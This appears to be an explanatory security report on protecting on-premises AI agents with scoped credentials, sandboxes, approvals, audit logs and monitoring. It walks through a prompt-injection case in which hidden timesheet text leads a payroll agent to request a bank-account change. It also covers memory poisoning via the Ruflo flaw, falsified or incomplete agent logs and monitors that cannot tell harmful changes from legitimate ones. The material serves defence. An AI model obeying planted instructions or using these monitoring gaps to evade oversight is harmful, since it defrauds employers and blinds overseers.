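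During a serious attack, a company may have to cut the agent off completely. The NSA and its partners recommend having a way to disconnect all inbound connections to an AI system during a major incident. Staff then lose the service, so the company should decide beforehand who can order the disconnection, including at night. Temporary blocks on access to a flaw also need an end date. Otherwise the company may treat the flaw as solved and leave the fix uninstalled, and attackers can reach the flaw again when someone removes the block for another reason.

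## Which access controls limit insiders and agents?

An organisation can limit an agent by giving it narrow, short-lived credentials that each connected system checks. It can limit users by applying their own permissions to whatever they ask the agent to do, and limit administrators by dividing important powers between several people. All of these controls still allow harmful actions that fall within someone's permissions. Hardware that hides an agent's memory from administrators can also fail against someone who can open the server.

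### A separate identity for each agent

A payroll system can't apply a rule to an agent unless it can identify that agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, backed by unique cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent then proves its identity by signing a fresh message with its private key, which never has to cross the network.

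NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes employees giving agents their own work logins as a common pattern, though it gives no count. Other agents use an API key, which is a long password for software and often works until someone cancels it. The key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can act as the agent.

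Agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account cause a similar problem. Other systems can't distinguish the agent from the employee, so they can't limit the agent separately or record which of the two took an action.

A separate identity for each agent shows which agent sent a request but not why. If a payroll agent follows planted instructions, its requests still carry the same valid identity. An administrator who controls the runtime may also be able to sign messages with the agent's private key.

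### Task tokens in a payroll agent

OpenAI recommends tying each piece of work to a task token that records who requested the work, which runtime is doing it and what it may involve. The runtime exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a particular system and action.

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to pay an employee $340 for overtime missing from last month's pay. She chooses "missed pay" from a list of approved jobs, and a task service creates the token. A colleague has hidden an instruction in the employee's timesheet for the agent to change the employee's bank account before paying. The model reads the timesheet and requests both the account change and the payment.

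| Step | Component that decides | Paying the overtime | Changing the bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm who started the task | Single sign-on service | Passes, because the clerk has signed in | Passes, because it is part of the same task |
| Exchange the task token for a credential | Credential service | Issues a ten-minute credential for one payment of up to $500 to this employee | Refuses, because the job doesn't include bank details |
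| Check the call | Payroll system | Accepts the payment request | Refuses if the runtime tries to use the payment credential |
| Approve the payment | Payroll manager, through the payroll system | Approves the amount and the account | Has nothing to approve |

The credential service rejects the change of bank account, even though the model was manipulated. The payroll system runs its own check in case the runtime is faulty or compromised. Together, these checks enforce the rule that the permissions of the user, the agent and the task must all allow an action.

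The colleague could instead have changed the hours on the timesheet. The credential would let the agent overpay by up to $160, and the manager would notice only if she compared the payment with another record. The loss is fairly small, but the clerk might handle dozens of such requests a month.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A thief who copies a credential at a random point in its lifetime can use it for half that time on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and five minutes for a ten-minute credential. But a thief who stays inside the runtime can keep collecting new credentials as tasks arrive, so the company also has to remove the intruder.

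OpenAI distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its access. If a company stops an agent that runs payroll, the agent's payment credential may still work until it expires, and revoking the credential may not stop a payment already under way. In an emergency, staff need to do both and then check the payroll system for changes.

### Checks at the affected system

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central service to check identity and permissions on every request. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A company can do both by having its payroll system, for example, get a decision from the central service and then enforce it. The payroll system should refuse requests when the central service is down, even though this means an outage can stop payroll.

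Older systems may be harder to fit into this arrangement. If a payroll program has only "read" and "write" permissions, it can't let a user make payments but stop them from adding a bank account. The company could put a gateway in front of the program to enforce this distinction, but anyone who can connect to the program directly, such as its database administrator, can bypass it.

Checks on amounts and recipients also miss some unauthorised decisions. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and price may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. To catch this, the company has to treat new commitments as a separate kind of action.

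### Sandboxes and outbound connections

A sandbox is an environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that limits the files, programs and network connections available to the software inside it. The NSA and its partners recommend running models in hardened sandboxes, behind firewalls that permit only listed connections. Installing an agent runtime doesn't necessarily create a sandbox, because isolation depends on the environment the runtime runs in.

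The payroll agent needs to reach the inference server, the timesheet system, the payroll system and the credential service. If the firewall blocks all other outbound connections, planted text can't make the agent send salaries directly to an outside address, whatever credentials it holds. OpenAI warns that an agent can bypass other controls if it has unrestricted network access and a shell, which runs operating-system commands.

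Data can still leave through a permitted connection. If the payroll agent can add notes to payslips, hidden text might make it put a manager's salary in a note that the attacker can read. A permitted server may also have flaws, as the package server did in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Ruflo and unsafe defaults

Limits on outgoing connections don't stop other people from connecting to the agent's tools. By default, Ruflo, an open-source program for coordinating groups of agents, let anyone who could reach it over the network use its tools without logging in. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, its 233 tools included ones for running commands, managing agents and changing databases. An attacker could read the owner's keys for model providers and plant entries in memory that altered the output for every user.

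Researchers at the security company Noma named the flaw RufRoot. The CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), dates from 9 July and rates the flaw's severity 10, the maximum. Version 3.16.3 fixes it. On the day of publication, CISA listed no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control.

Whether outsiders could reach a copy of Ruflo depended on its owner's firewalls and network segmentation, as Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* notes. The project's more than 67,000 GitHub stars don't measure how many copies were exposed in this way. A firewall at the edge of a company's network wouldn't have stopped an employee inside it. Ruflo ran in a container, which limited where an attacker's commands could run, but the attacker could still get the provider keys and the agents' memory from there.

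Installing the fix doesn't remove entries that an attacker has already planted in memory, as Callahan points out on the news site Forkast. The owner has to inspect the memory or restore a clean copy.

GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) describes a similar unsafe default in MCP Connect, which, like Ruflo, links agents to tools. MCP Connect required no login unless the owner set an access token. Before launching an agent, a company can check for this flaw by trying to reach each component from an ordinary employee's computer without a password.

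### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, and requiring a person to approve high-impact ones. In payroll, a company can easily correct a draft payslip but may not be able to recover a bank transfer. So the manager in the example approves the payment but not each search of the timesheets.

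People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone floods a victim's phone with login requests until the victim accepts one. If the payroll manager had to approve 240 actions a day and spent 15 seconds on each, she would spend an hour on approvals without time to open any timesheets. If only the day's eight transfers above $200 needed approval, she could spend seven and a half minutes on each in the same hour. An attacker could still split a theft into payments of $199, so the payroll system would also need a daily limit.

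OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The payroll system should take these details from the pending payment rather than from the model's summary, which could be misleading if the model has followed planted instructions.

Approval can also come too late. If an agent has already read confidential records to draft a letter, a manager can't undo that by rejecting the letter. According to NIST, agents can also ask users for extra information during a task and might ask for a password. An employee who is used to helping the agent may provide it.

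### Carrying the user's permissions with the request

The payroll system has to identify both the agent and the person using it. If the runtime presents only the agent's account, the system can't apply the user's permissions, which was the problem with the patching agent. If the runtime presents only the user's login, the system can't limit the agent separately. A delegated credential identifies both, so the system can check the permissions of each.

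In the payroll example, the clerk's identity passes from the single sign-on service to the task token and then to every credential, without going through the model. If an intern types "I am the payroll manager" into the chat, the model may treat this as true, but the credentials still identify the intern.

The clerk's identity must also stay attached to the request when one agent passes work to another. If the payroll agent asks a reporting agent for last year's overtime figures, the reporting agent should get no more access than the clerk's task allows. NIST points to a draft specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original permissions between agents and help narrow them at each step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not pass on authority unless each grant is recorded and has an expiry time.

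Permissions may be too crude. Many companies assign access by job title, so every payroll clerk can open every pay record. The NSA and its partners prefer rules that also consider other attributes, where a company can manage them. These could let a clerk see only her own region's records and prevent her from changing her own pay.

Scheduled tasks need different treatment because nobody is signed in when they start. If the agent prepares a pay report at 2 a.m., the company can give that task its own narrow permissions and name an employee responsible for it. When that employee leaves, the task should stop until someone else takes responsibility.

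A clerk with permission to pay overtime can still pay for hours nobody worked, and an outsider who steals her login gets the same permissions. The NSA and its partners recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a physical security key. This makes it much harder to steal a login through a fake website, but malware on the clerk's computer could still send requests after she signs in.

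### Dividing administrators' powers

The checks on the payroll agent restrict its administrators only if different people manage the components. If one team manages the runtime, another manages the task and credential services, and a third manages the payroll system, a dishonest runtime administrator could steal a payment credential during a task but could not create one for changing bank accounts. Someone who managed all three could issue any credential or edit the payroll records directly.

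Dividing duties this way makes the credential service a valuable target, because its administrators could grant themselves access to many other systems. They should therefore need a colleague's approval before changing its rules. The NSA and its partners recommend this two-person control for model weights, and it works equally well for an agent's instructions, tools and approval settings.

One administrator could propose a configuration change and another could review it. A separate system would then sign the approved version, and the runtime would load only signed versions. The signing system has to enforce the second approval, because an administrator could ignore a written policy.

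If one administrator in 1,000 were willing to sabotage a system, and administrators acted independently, both members would be willing in only one pair in a million. This calculation could fail because real administrators aren't independent. They may be friends or relatives, like the Akhter twins, who worked for the same company, or the reviewer may approve everything without reading it.

A small company with one administrator could pay an outside firm to provide the second approval, though this adds another group of people with privileged access. In an emergency, such as a payroll system failure at night, waiting for a second person could delay wages, so some companies may want an emergency account that one person can use. That account would also let a dishonest administrator act alone, at least until someone reviewed its use.

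### Workstations, keys and signatures

The NSA and its partners recommend that administrators do their privileged work on dedicated computers. An administrator who reads email on one machine and manages the agent from another is less likely to lose control of the agent to a phishing email. The dedicated machine offers little protection against a dishonest administrator.

A hardware security module is a separate device that stores secret keys and uses them without revealing them. If the key that signs the agent's configuration is stored in such a module, an administrator can't copy the key. An administrator with permission to use the module can still sign a harmful configuration, so signing also needs approval from a second person.

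The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar cryptographic checks on task definitions and commands. These checks can reveal an unauthorised edit to the payroll agent's standing instructions. They are less useful for memory, because a signature does not show whether a new entry is true. An administrator with full control of the machine could also install a modified runtime that skips the checks.

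### When an administrator leaves

A company should close all of a departing administrator's accounts no later than the dismissal meeting, which the Akhter twins' employer failed to do. It must also replace any shared keys the administrator could have copied, because those keys still work after the administrator's accounts are closed.

Separate identities and short-lived credentials make it easier to remove a departing administrator's access. If the payroll agent uses one permanent key that five administrators have seen, the company has to replace the key whenever one of them leaves, which may interrupt payroll. If the agent's credentials last ten minutes, the company mainly has to revoke the administrator's access to the services that issue them. Neither measure recovers copied data or undoes malicious changes already made.

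### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Signed configuration fails if an administrator can replace the program that checks the signature. Confidential computing addresses this by making the processor protect the agent's software from the machine's own administrator. It can also protect a supplier's encrypted model weights on a customer's premises:

1. The processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The administrator can switch the virtual machine off but can't read its contents.
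2. The processor computes a hash of the software that starts inside it.
3. The supplier's server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The processor returns a report that contains the hash and the random number, signed with an attestation key. The chip maker's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
5. The supplier's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
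6. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key for the weights over a connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine.

The exchange in steps 3 to 5 is called remote attestation. When the model runs on a graphics chip, that chip also needs protection and has to produce its own evidence. An air-gapped site can't contact the supplier, so it would need a local server to run the checks, preferably one controlled by someone other than the agent's administrators. The same method could protect the payroll agent's credentials or the prompts that contain staff salaries.

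*TEE.fail*, a research project on attacking trusted execution environments, describes them as meant to protect whole virtual machines or graphics chips even from attackers who otherwise control the system. This protection is much stronger than ordinary encryption against an administrator who has only remote access.

However, attestation doesn't show that the approved software is safe. If the company had approved a version of Ollama with the memory flaw, an employee could still have exploited the flaw by sending requests to the server, because the protected software itself would have returned the data. The protection also ends when data leave the virtual machine. If the runtime writes prompts to an ordinary log file, an administrator can read them there.

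### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access can defeat these protections. According to The Hacker News (2025), they built a device for less than $1,000 that records all traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type used in recent servers.

The traffic is encrypted, but deterministically, so the same data at the same place in memory encrypts to the same result. An attacker who watches for repeated patterns can gradually work out some of the contents. The researchers used this weakness to extract secret keys from systems protected by Intel's and AMD's current technologies, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

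Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports. A customer's technician could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the supplier's server might then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics chips, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. SecurityWeek reports that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

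According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection.

The attack requires someone to fit a device inside the server, so a stolen administrator login isn't enough. A company can make this harder by locking the server cabinets and requiring two people for repairs. It could also keep people who administer the agent out of the server room. A model supplier has less control, because the customer owns the building and decides who enters it. If the customer itself might want to copy the weights, confidential computing alone isn't enough protection.

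### Recommendations without measurements

The NSA and its partners, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and OpenAI recommend many of the same controls. None reports how much each control reduces harm or how many organisations use it. The controls are mostly old and the reasoning behind them is sound, but that doesn't show how often they would fail in a company's own agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that methods for testing agent security are immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reproduce real working conditions. Partly for this reason, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A payroll agent that makes payments would not qualify, even with every control in place.

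NIST is working on more detailed guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but still describes it as a potential project.

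In a separate project, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It aimed to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* contained an annotated outline for predictive AI, but the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still only proposals. The title follows a September 2026 executive order requiring federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

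A company can test its controls by placing malicious instructions in material the agent retrieves and confirming that the controls prevent harm, as OpenAI recommends. For the payroll agent, testers could hide an instruction in a dummy employee's timesheet telling the agent to change a bank account. They would check that the credential service rejects the change, then turn off that service's check and repeat the test to see whether the payroll system also rejects it.

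## What can monitoring detect, and who watches the administrators?

Monitoring can usually show which agent took an action and for whom, but it is much worse at telling harmful actions from ordinary ones. An administrator who controls the agent's machine can also stop or falsify its logs. An organisation therefore needs a second record that the agent's administrators can't change, and someone outside their team to compare it with those logs.

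### What an audit log has to connect

After an incident, an investigator has to trace a change in a company system back to the request that led to it. An audit log therefore has to connect the person who made the request, the agent and its version, the task, each tool call, the authority the agent used and the resulting change. The table shows an entry for the payroll agent's $340 overtime payment.

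| Part of the entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Payroll clerk 17, signed in at 10:31 | Who asked? |
| Agent and version | Payroll agent 2.4, with hashes of its model and instructions | Was this the approved version, with all its fixes? |
| Task | Task 8841, "missed pay" for employee 302 | What was the agent supposed to do? |
| Tool call | 10:40, pay $340 to employee 302, account ending 719 | What exactly did it request? |
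| Authority | Credential 5512, one payment of up to $500; payroll manager approved at 10:44 | What allowed it? |
| Effect | Payroll system sent payment 20731 at 10:45 | What changed? |

If the employee never receives the money, the investigator can compare the account number in the entry with the one in her personnel file. If version 2.4 turns out to be faulty, the investigator can find every other payment that version made. But the entry can't show whether the manager read the timesheet before approving the payment, or whether the hours on it were accurate.

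A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) sets a minimum of seven items for audit records: the agent's identity; the person or system it acts for; the tool or resource; the requested action and the decision on it; the time and a shared reference number; the risk assessment behind the decision; and any later revocation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list omits details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A payroll log with only these items could show that the agent made an approved payment but not the amount or the account. OpenAI's minimum list includes the destination and the result.

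The IETF list could still change because the draft is unfinished. It began as Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), and an IETF working group has since adopted it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question.

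### Five sources of evidence

An investigator usually has to combine several sources, because each covers only part of what happened.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Tasks, prompts, tool calls and results | Anything the runtime fails to log, and any use of its credentials elsewhere |
| Model inputs and outputs | The text the model received and produced | Whether a requested action took place |
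| Operating system | Changed files, started programs and the processes responsible | The meaning of a change, and events on other machines |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and activity within one machine |
| Affected application | The change and the account that made it | The request behind it, and attempts that never reached the application |

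The runtime's log is often the most detailed, but it can have gaps even if nobody has tampered with it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. For example, if the model requested several actions in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection, so nothing in the log suggested a gap.

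Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal falsified logs either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. A human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

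Comparing logs from separate systems works better. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a log:

- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, so the agent followed the policy.
- For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the approval server's complete log has no matching approval. The agent broke the policy.
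- For a third, the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether a person approved the email, and it would be wrong to report a violation.
- Finally, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed and intact log contains only three. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

Giving the agent its own account would make the last case easier to resolve. Other gaps are harder to close. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may act outside the part of a system that an organisation monitors, and that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive.

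### When the model also runs on-premises

If an agent uses a remote model, the provider receives every prompt. It can scan prompts for misuse, spot the same attack against several customers and suspend an account. It may also keep its own copy of the requests, which the customer's administrators can't edit. In one set of Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's stored copy of every call exactly matched the researchers' independent record. A customer's ability to obtain such a copy after an incident would depend on its contract and how long the provider keeps the data.

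A company that also runs the model on site has none of this provider-side monitoring. It learns of attacks on other organisations only if someone shares the information. Its administrators may also control every record of what the model received and produced. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the runtime wrote its log.

The company can create a second record by copying the traffic between the runtime and the inference server to a machine that another team runs. Dai and colleagues tested a similar record, which also covered the programs the agent ran, on coding agents in a test environment. They checked the record and the runtime's log against each other to find missing and invented log entries. Using rules they had fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. The method finds only false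 logs, so it would miss a harmful action that the runtime logged accurately.

### Monitoring changes to persistent state

Chen and colleagues tested how well an operating system can protect a hijacked agent's persistent state from the agent itself. They ran a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux and gave it coding, knowledge work, IT operations and general assistance tasks.

They defined 23 kinds of harmful change, which varied by target (memory, instructions or configuration), by method (overwriting, adding, deleting or making a file unreadable) and by size, from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer. Five Linux sources recorded system activity. Inotify and fanotify report file events, auditd logs system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), eBPF traces processes, and Sysdig captures system calls for later replay.

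The researchers collected 55 attack runs. In 35, the model followed malicious text and saved a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly, using the agent's permissions. They compared the attack runs with 60 ordinary runs, 32 of which saved lasting changes for legitimate reasons.

To test prevention, researchers tried five ways of locking a memory file against six ways of changing it. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting it, but the agent could still delete or replace it. Marking the file as immutable blocked all six changes, as did the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock, but all three also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

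The detectors had a similar problem:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Changes to those files that match set rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
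| Statistical baseline, all work together | Unusual size or timing of changes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical baseline, by kind of work | The same, compared with similar work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned patterns in size, timing and similar features | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | The same features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a sum of small decision trees | The same features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

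AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 ordinary runs that changed persistent state and on no others, so it was detecting change in general. STIDE even flagged 26 of the 28 ordinary runs that changed nothing. The last five detectors had fewer false alarms but could analyze only the 23 attacks that wrote to a file and had usable size data, so CART caught 15 of the 55 attacks (27%). UNICORN also couldn't process every run.

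The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because the 60 ordinary runs covered only 20 tasks, each run three times. For Falco, the 95% confidence interval is 20% to 48%.

The underlying difficulty is that a harmful change can look identical to a legitimate one. Suppose the payroll agent adds a note to its memory that employee 302 prefers payslips by post. On another day, hidden text makes it add a note of the same length that employee 302 may change bank details by email. In both cases the same account appends the same number of bytes to the same file. If π(x) is the information a detector receives about an operation x, then:

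π(harmful change) = π(legitimate change)

The detector must therefore classify both the same way, however good its rules are. Reading the text of the notes would provide more information, but the detector would still need a way to check whether this employee is really allowed to change bank details by email.

Monitoring was much better at tracing a change to its source. In 21 attacks and 21 matching ordinary runs, the researchers identified the changed file and the agent's process every time. This helps an investigator who already suspects a change, but it doesn't show which changes are suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, sending updates to persistent state through a separate trusted program that could check each one against the agent's current task.

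When the agent couldn't reach the backups, the researchers restored the correct files after all eight attacks they tried. An attack destroyed the backups when the agent's own account could write to them.

The researchers in these tests knew which copy was clean, but a company often wouldn't. If someone plants a false memory on 3 May and the company notices on 20 May, every nightly backup from 3 May onwards contains it. Restoring the latest backup would bring the false memory back, while restoring the one from 2 May would also erase more than two weeks of legitimate updates. The loss depends on the type of work, since coding runs changed an average of 0.15 items of persistent state, compared with 2.09 for operations runs.

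Chen and colleagues assumed that the operating system, monitoring and backups were trustworthy. A dishonest administrator could tamper with all three, so these results don't show how well the same tools would work against one.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector much better than those in the table can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

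real alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 a day

false alarms = 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day

Fewer than 2 of the roughly 102 alarms each day are real. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need 17 hours a day to check them all. Even if the detector caught every harmful action, only 2 of 102 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 5,600 harmless actions.

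The company could instead apply the detector only to actions that move money or change bank details. If there are 200 of these a day, including both harmful ones, the same detector produces about two real and two false alarms. But it would miss a false memory that causes harm later.

Chen and colleagues' rates can't be used directly in this calculation because they are per run, not per action. Even at the lowest rate in their table, 3 in 60, an agent with 500 ordinary runs daily would cause about 25 false alarms a day.

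Mismatched records can trigger an alarm without anyone having to guess what looks unusual. If the payroll system contains a payment with no matching agent task, either someone bypassed the agent's controls or a log is incomplete, and both are worth investigating.

### Protecting logs from administrators

An administrator who has permission to switch off a detector or delete its log can avoid being caught by it. The simplest protection is to send a copy of each log entry, within seconds, to a system that a different team controls. Muneeb Akhter destroyed logs as well as databases, but copies on a system where he had no account would have been much harder to destroy.

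Write-once storage adds protection against the people who run the second system. If the company sets it up strictly, nobody can change or delete an entry until a fixed date. The agent's administrators can still stop sending new entries or send false ones.

A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

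In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the one before it, so hiding a change to entry 50 means recalculating its hash and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log can do that. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, notes that a complete rewrite is detectable only if the latest hash is also stored elsewhere. Even if the company sends that hash to an outside auditor every hour, an administrator can rewrite entries undetected if they were added after the last hash was sent.

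*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording such hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, because an append-only log that an organisation runs itself still depends on trust in the log's operator. For many companies, an auditor's server could serve the same purpose, provided the auditor doesn't collude with the administrators.

None of this proves that an entry was true when the runtime wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a runtime omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed its check in all 28. Zhao proves a more general limit. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both, and in another case it sends and logs the same two, then sends an unapproved third without logging it. The logs are identical, so no test of the log alone can distinguish the two cases.

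The second system should also raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. The agent's machine could send a numbered signal every minute, so a missing number would reveal a gap. Such an alarm might have exposed the attacker who switched off audit logging on VulnCheck's Langflow decoy. Planned restarts will cause false alarms, and an administrator could hide an action during a restart. The log team should therefore compare the connected systems' records for that period too.

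The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access. A reviewer of the payroll agent should start with the bank's list of payments and look for matching log entries, because a review that starts with the log can't find unlogged payments. If 1% of payments have no log entry, a random sample of 40 payments will include none of them about two-thirds of the time (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). Software can check every payment against the log instead of a sample.

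### Staff prompts in the logs

These protections create a privacy problem. If the company logs every prompt, its logs will include the employee's question about time off for an operation and the leave record the agent retrieved for her. Sending copies to a second team or an outside firm lets more people read them. Employees who know this might use an unapproved agent for sensitive questions.

OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action, and as little private content as possible. The company could, for example, keep task numbers, tool calls and approvals for a year but delete full prompts after 30 days. Until then, it could encrypt the prompts and require two people to open them for a named investigation.

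Deleting prompts makes some attacks harder to explain. If the company discovers a takeover after two months, it may no longer have the hidden text that caused the takeover. If it kept a hash of each document the agent read, it could check whether the stored document has changed since, but it couldn't recover the original text from the hash.

Write-once storage can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. In Kodathala's design, the system erases the encrypted content of an entry but leaves the entry itself in place, so the hash chain still passes its check. If the storage doesn't allow erasing content, the company can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the data.

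### After an alert

Most alarms in the example above were false, so an automatic response should be easy to undo. Holding one payment for an hour does little harm, but shutting down the payroll agent 100 times a day would make it useless. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to narrow measures that the organisation has approved in advance, and leaving serious or unclear incidents to people.

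If a person confirms the alert, the response has four parts:

1. **Suspend the agent.** Staff pause its tasks and hold pending payments, but leave the machine on because its memory may contain evidence.
2. **Revoke its access.** They cancel its credentials and check that connected systems stop accepting them. The IETF draft forbids systems from relying on a stored approval after they receive notice that it is no longer valid.
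3. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the machine's memory, the agent's persistent state and the logs, then record hashes of the copies so that others can check them later.
4. **Restore the service.** They reinstall approved software, choose a copy of the persistent state from before the first harmful change, and review later updates before putting them back. They also have to correct any payroll records the agent changed, because restoring the agent doesn't undo its actions elsewhere.

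If an administrator is the suspect, someone else must receive the alert and carry out these steps. The company should cut off the suspect's access before they learn of the investigation. Davis Lu's code ran when his employer disabled his account, so before cutting off access, staff should make sure they have backups the suspect can't reach.

OpenAI recommends running incident response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the payroll agent, a drill could measure how long the payroll system keeps accepting a credential after staff revoke it.

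## Is an on-premises agent riskier than one run by a provider?

An on-premises agent is usually riskier for an organisation that patches slowly, but it can be safer for one that patches quickly and keeps outsiders off its network. Neither arrangement is always safer, because each gives a different group of people access to the agent. Prompt injection and misuse by ordinary users matter less to the choice, since the harm they do depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

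### The case for on-premises

Suppose a hospital has an agent that answers doctors' questions from patient records. If every part of it runs on the hospital's own servers, the records never leave the building. The provider's staff can't read them, and a fault in how a provider separates its customers can't expose the records to another customer. An outsider has to get into the hospital's network before sending the agent a request, while anyone on the internet can try to log in to a typical hosted service.

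A provider that holds records from hundreds of hospitals is also a more attractive target than any one hospital. A single mistake by the provider can affect every hospital at once, however careful each has been.

The hospital also decides when its agent changes. A provider might replace the model behind a hosted agent overnight, and the new model might be worse at telling apart two drugs with similar names. On the hospital's own servers, the version its staff tested stays in place until they replace it.

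### The case for a provider

That control over changes also delays security fixes, which don't reach the hospital's agent until hospital staff install them. A provider can fix its own servers before it tells anyone about a flaw, so attackers may never get a chance to use it.

A large provider can also afford specialists who watch for attacks at night and at weekends, while a hospital's IT department may have nobody who knows what normal traffic to an inference server looks like.

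Finally, the hospital's own administrators would lose their direct access to the model, the agent's memory and the main logs.

### Why counting threats doesn't settle it

Moia and colleagues conclude that models on external servers face more threats than models on a user's own device. This might look like evidence against provider-hosted agents, but their "external servers" include a company's own servers as well as a cloud company's. They list threats for four example systems:

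| Example system | Threats listed |
|---|---|
| Developing a chatbot's model on company premises | 6 |
| Chatbot running on a user's device | 9 |
| Application that uses a model in the cloud | 14 |
| Agent split between a user's device and the cloud | 11 |

None of the four is an on-premises agent in daily use, so the counts can't show whether one is safer than a hosted agent.

The number of listed threats is a poor measure of risk. The agent has fewer listed threats than the cloud application, although an agent can usually do more damage. Its list has no separate entry for service disruption, even though agents are much more susceptible to it than chatbots, according to the same review. The count also depends on how finely the review divides threats. Splitting "insider" into reading prompts, changing settings and altering the model would add two threats to the list without making the system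 any less safe.

Risk depends on how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do:

expected yearly loss = sum over all threats of (chance in a year × loss if it happens)

In a given year, nine threats that each have a 1% chance of costing $10,000 add up to an expected loss of $900, while one threat with a 5% chance of costing $1 million has an expected loss of $50,000.

The review's direct comparison of company premises with the cloud is more useful. Moia and colleagues consider on-premises systems more complex to secure, because the company has to buy, install and configure tools that a cloud customer can switch on with a click, but the company doesn't have to trust a third party. They also think insider attacks are more likely on a third party's infrastructure, because the third party's staff have access as well as the company's own. The severity score doesn't reflect this difference.

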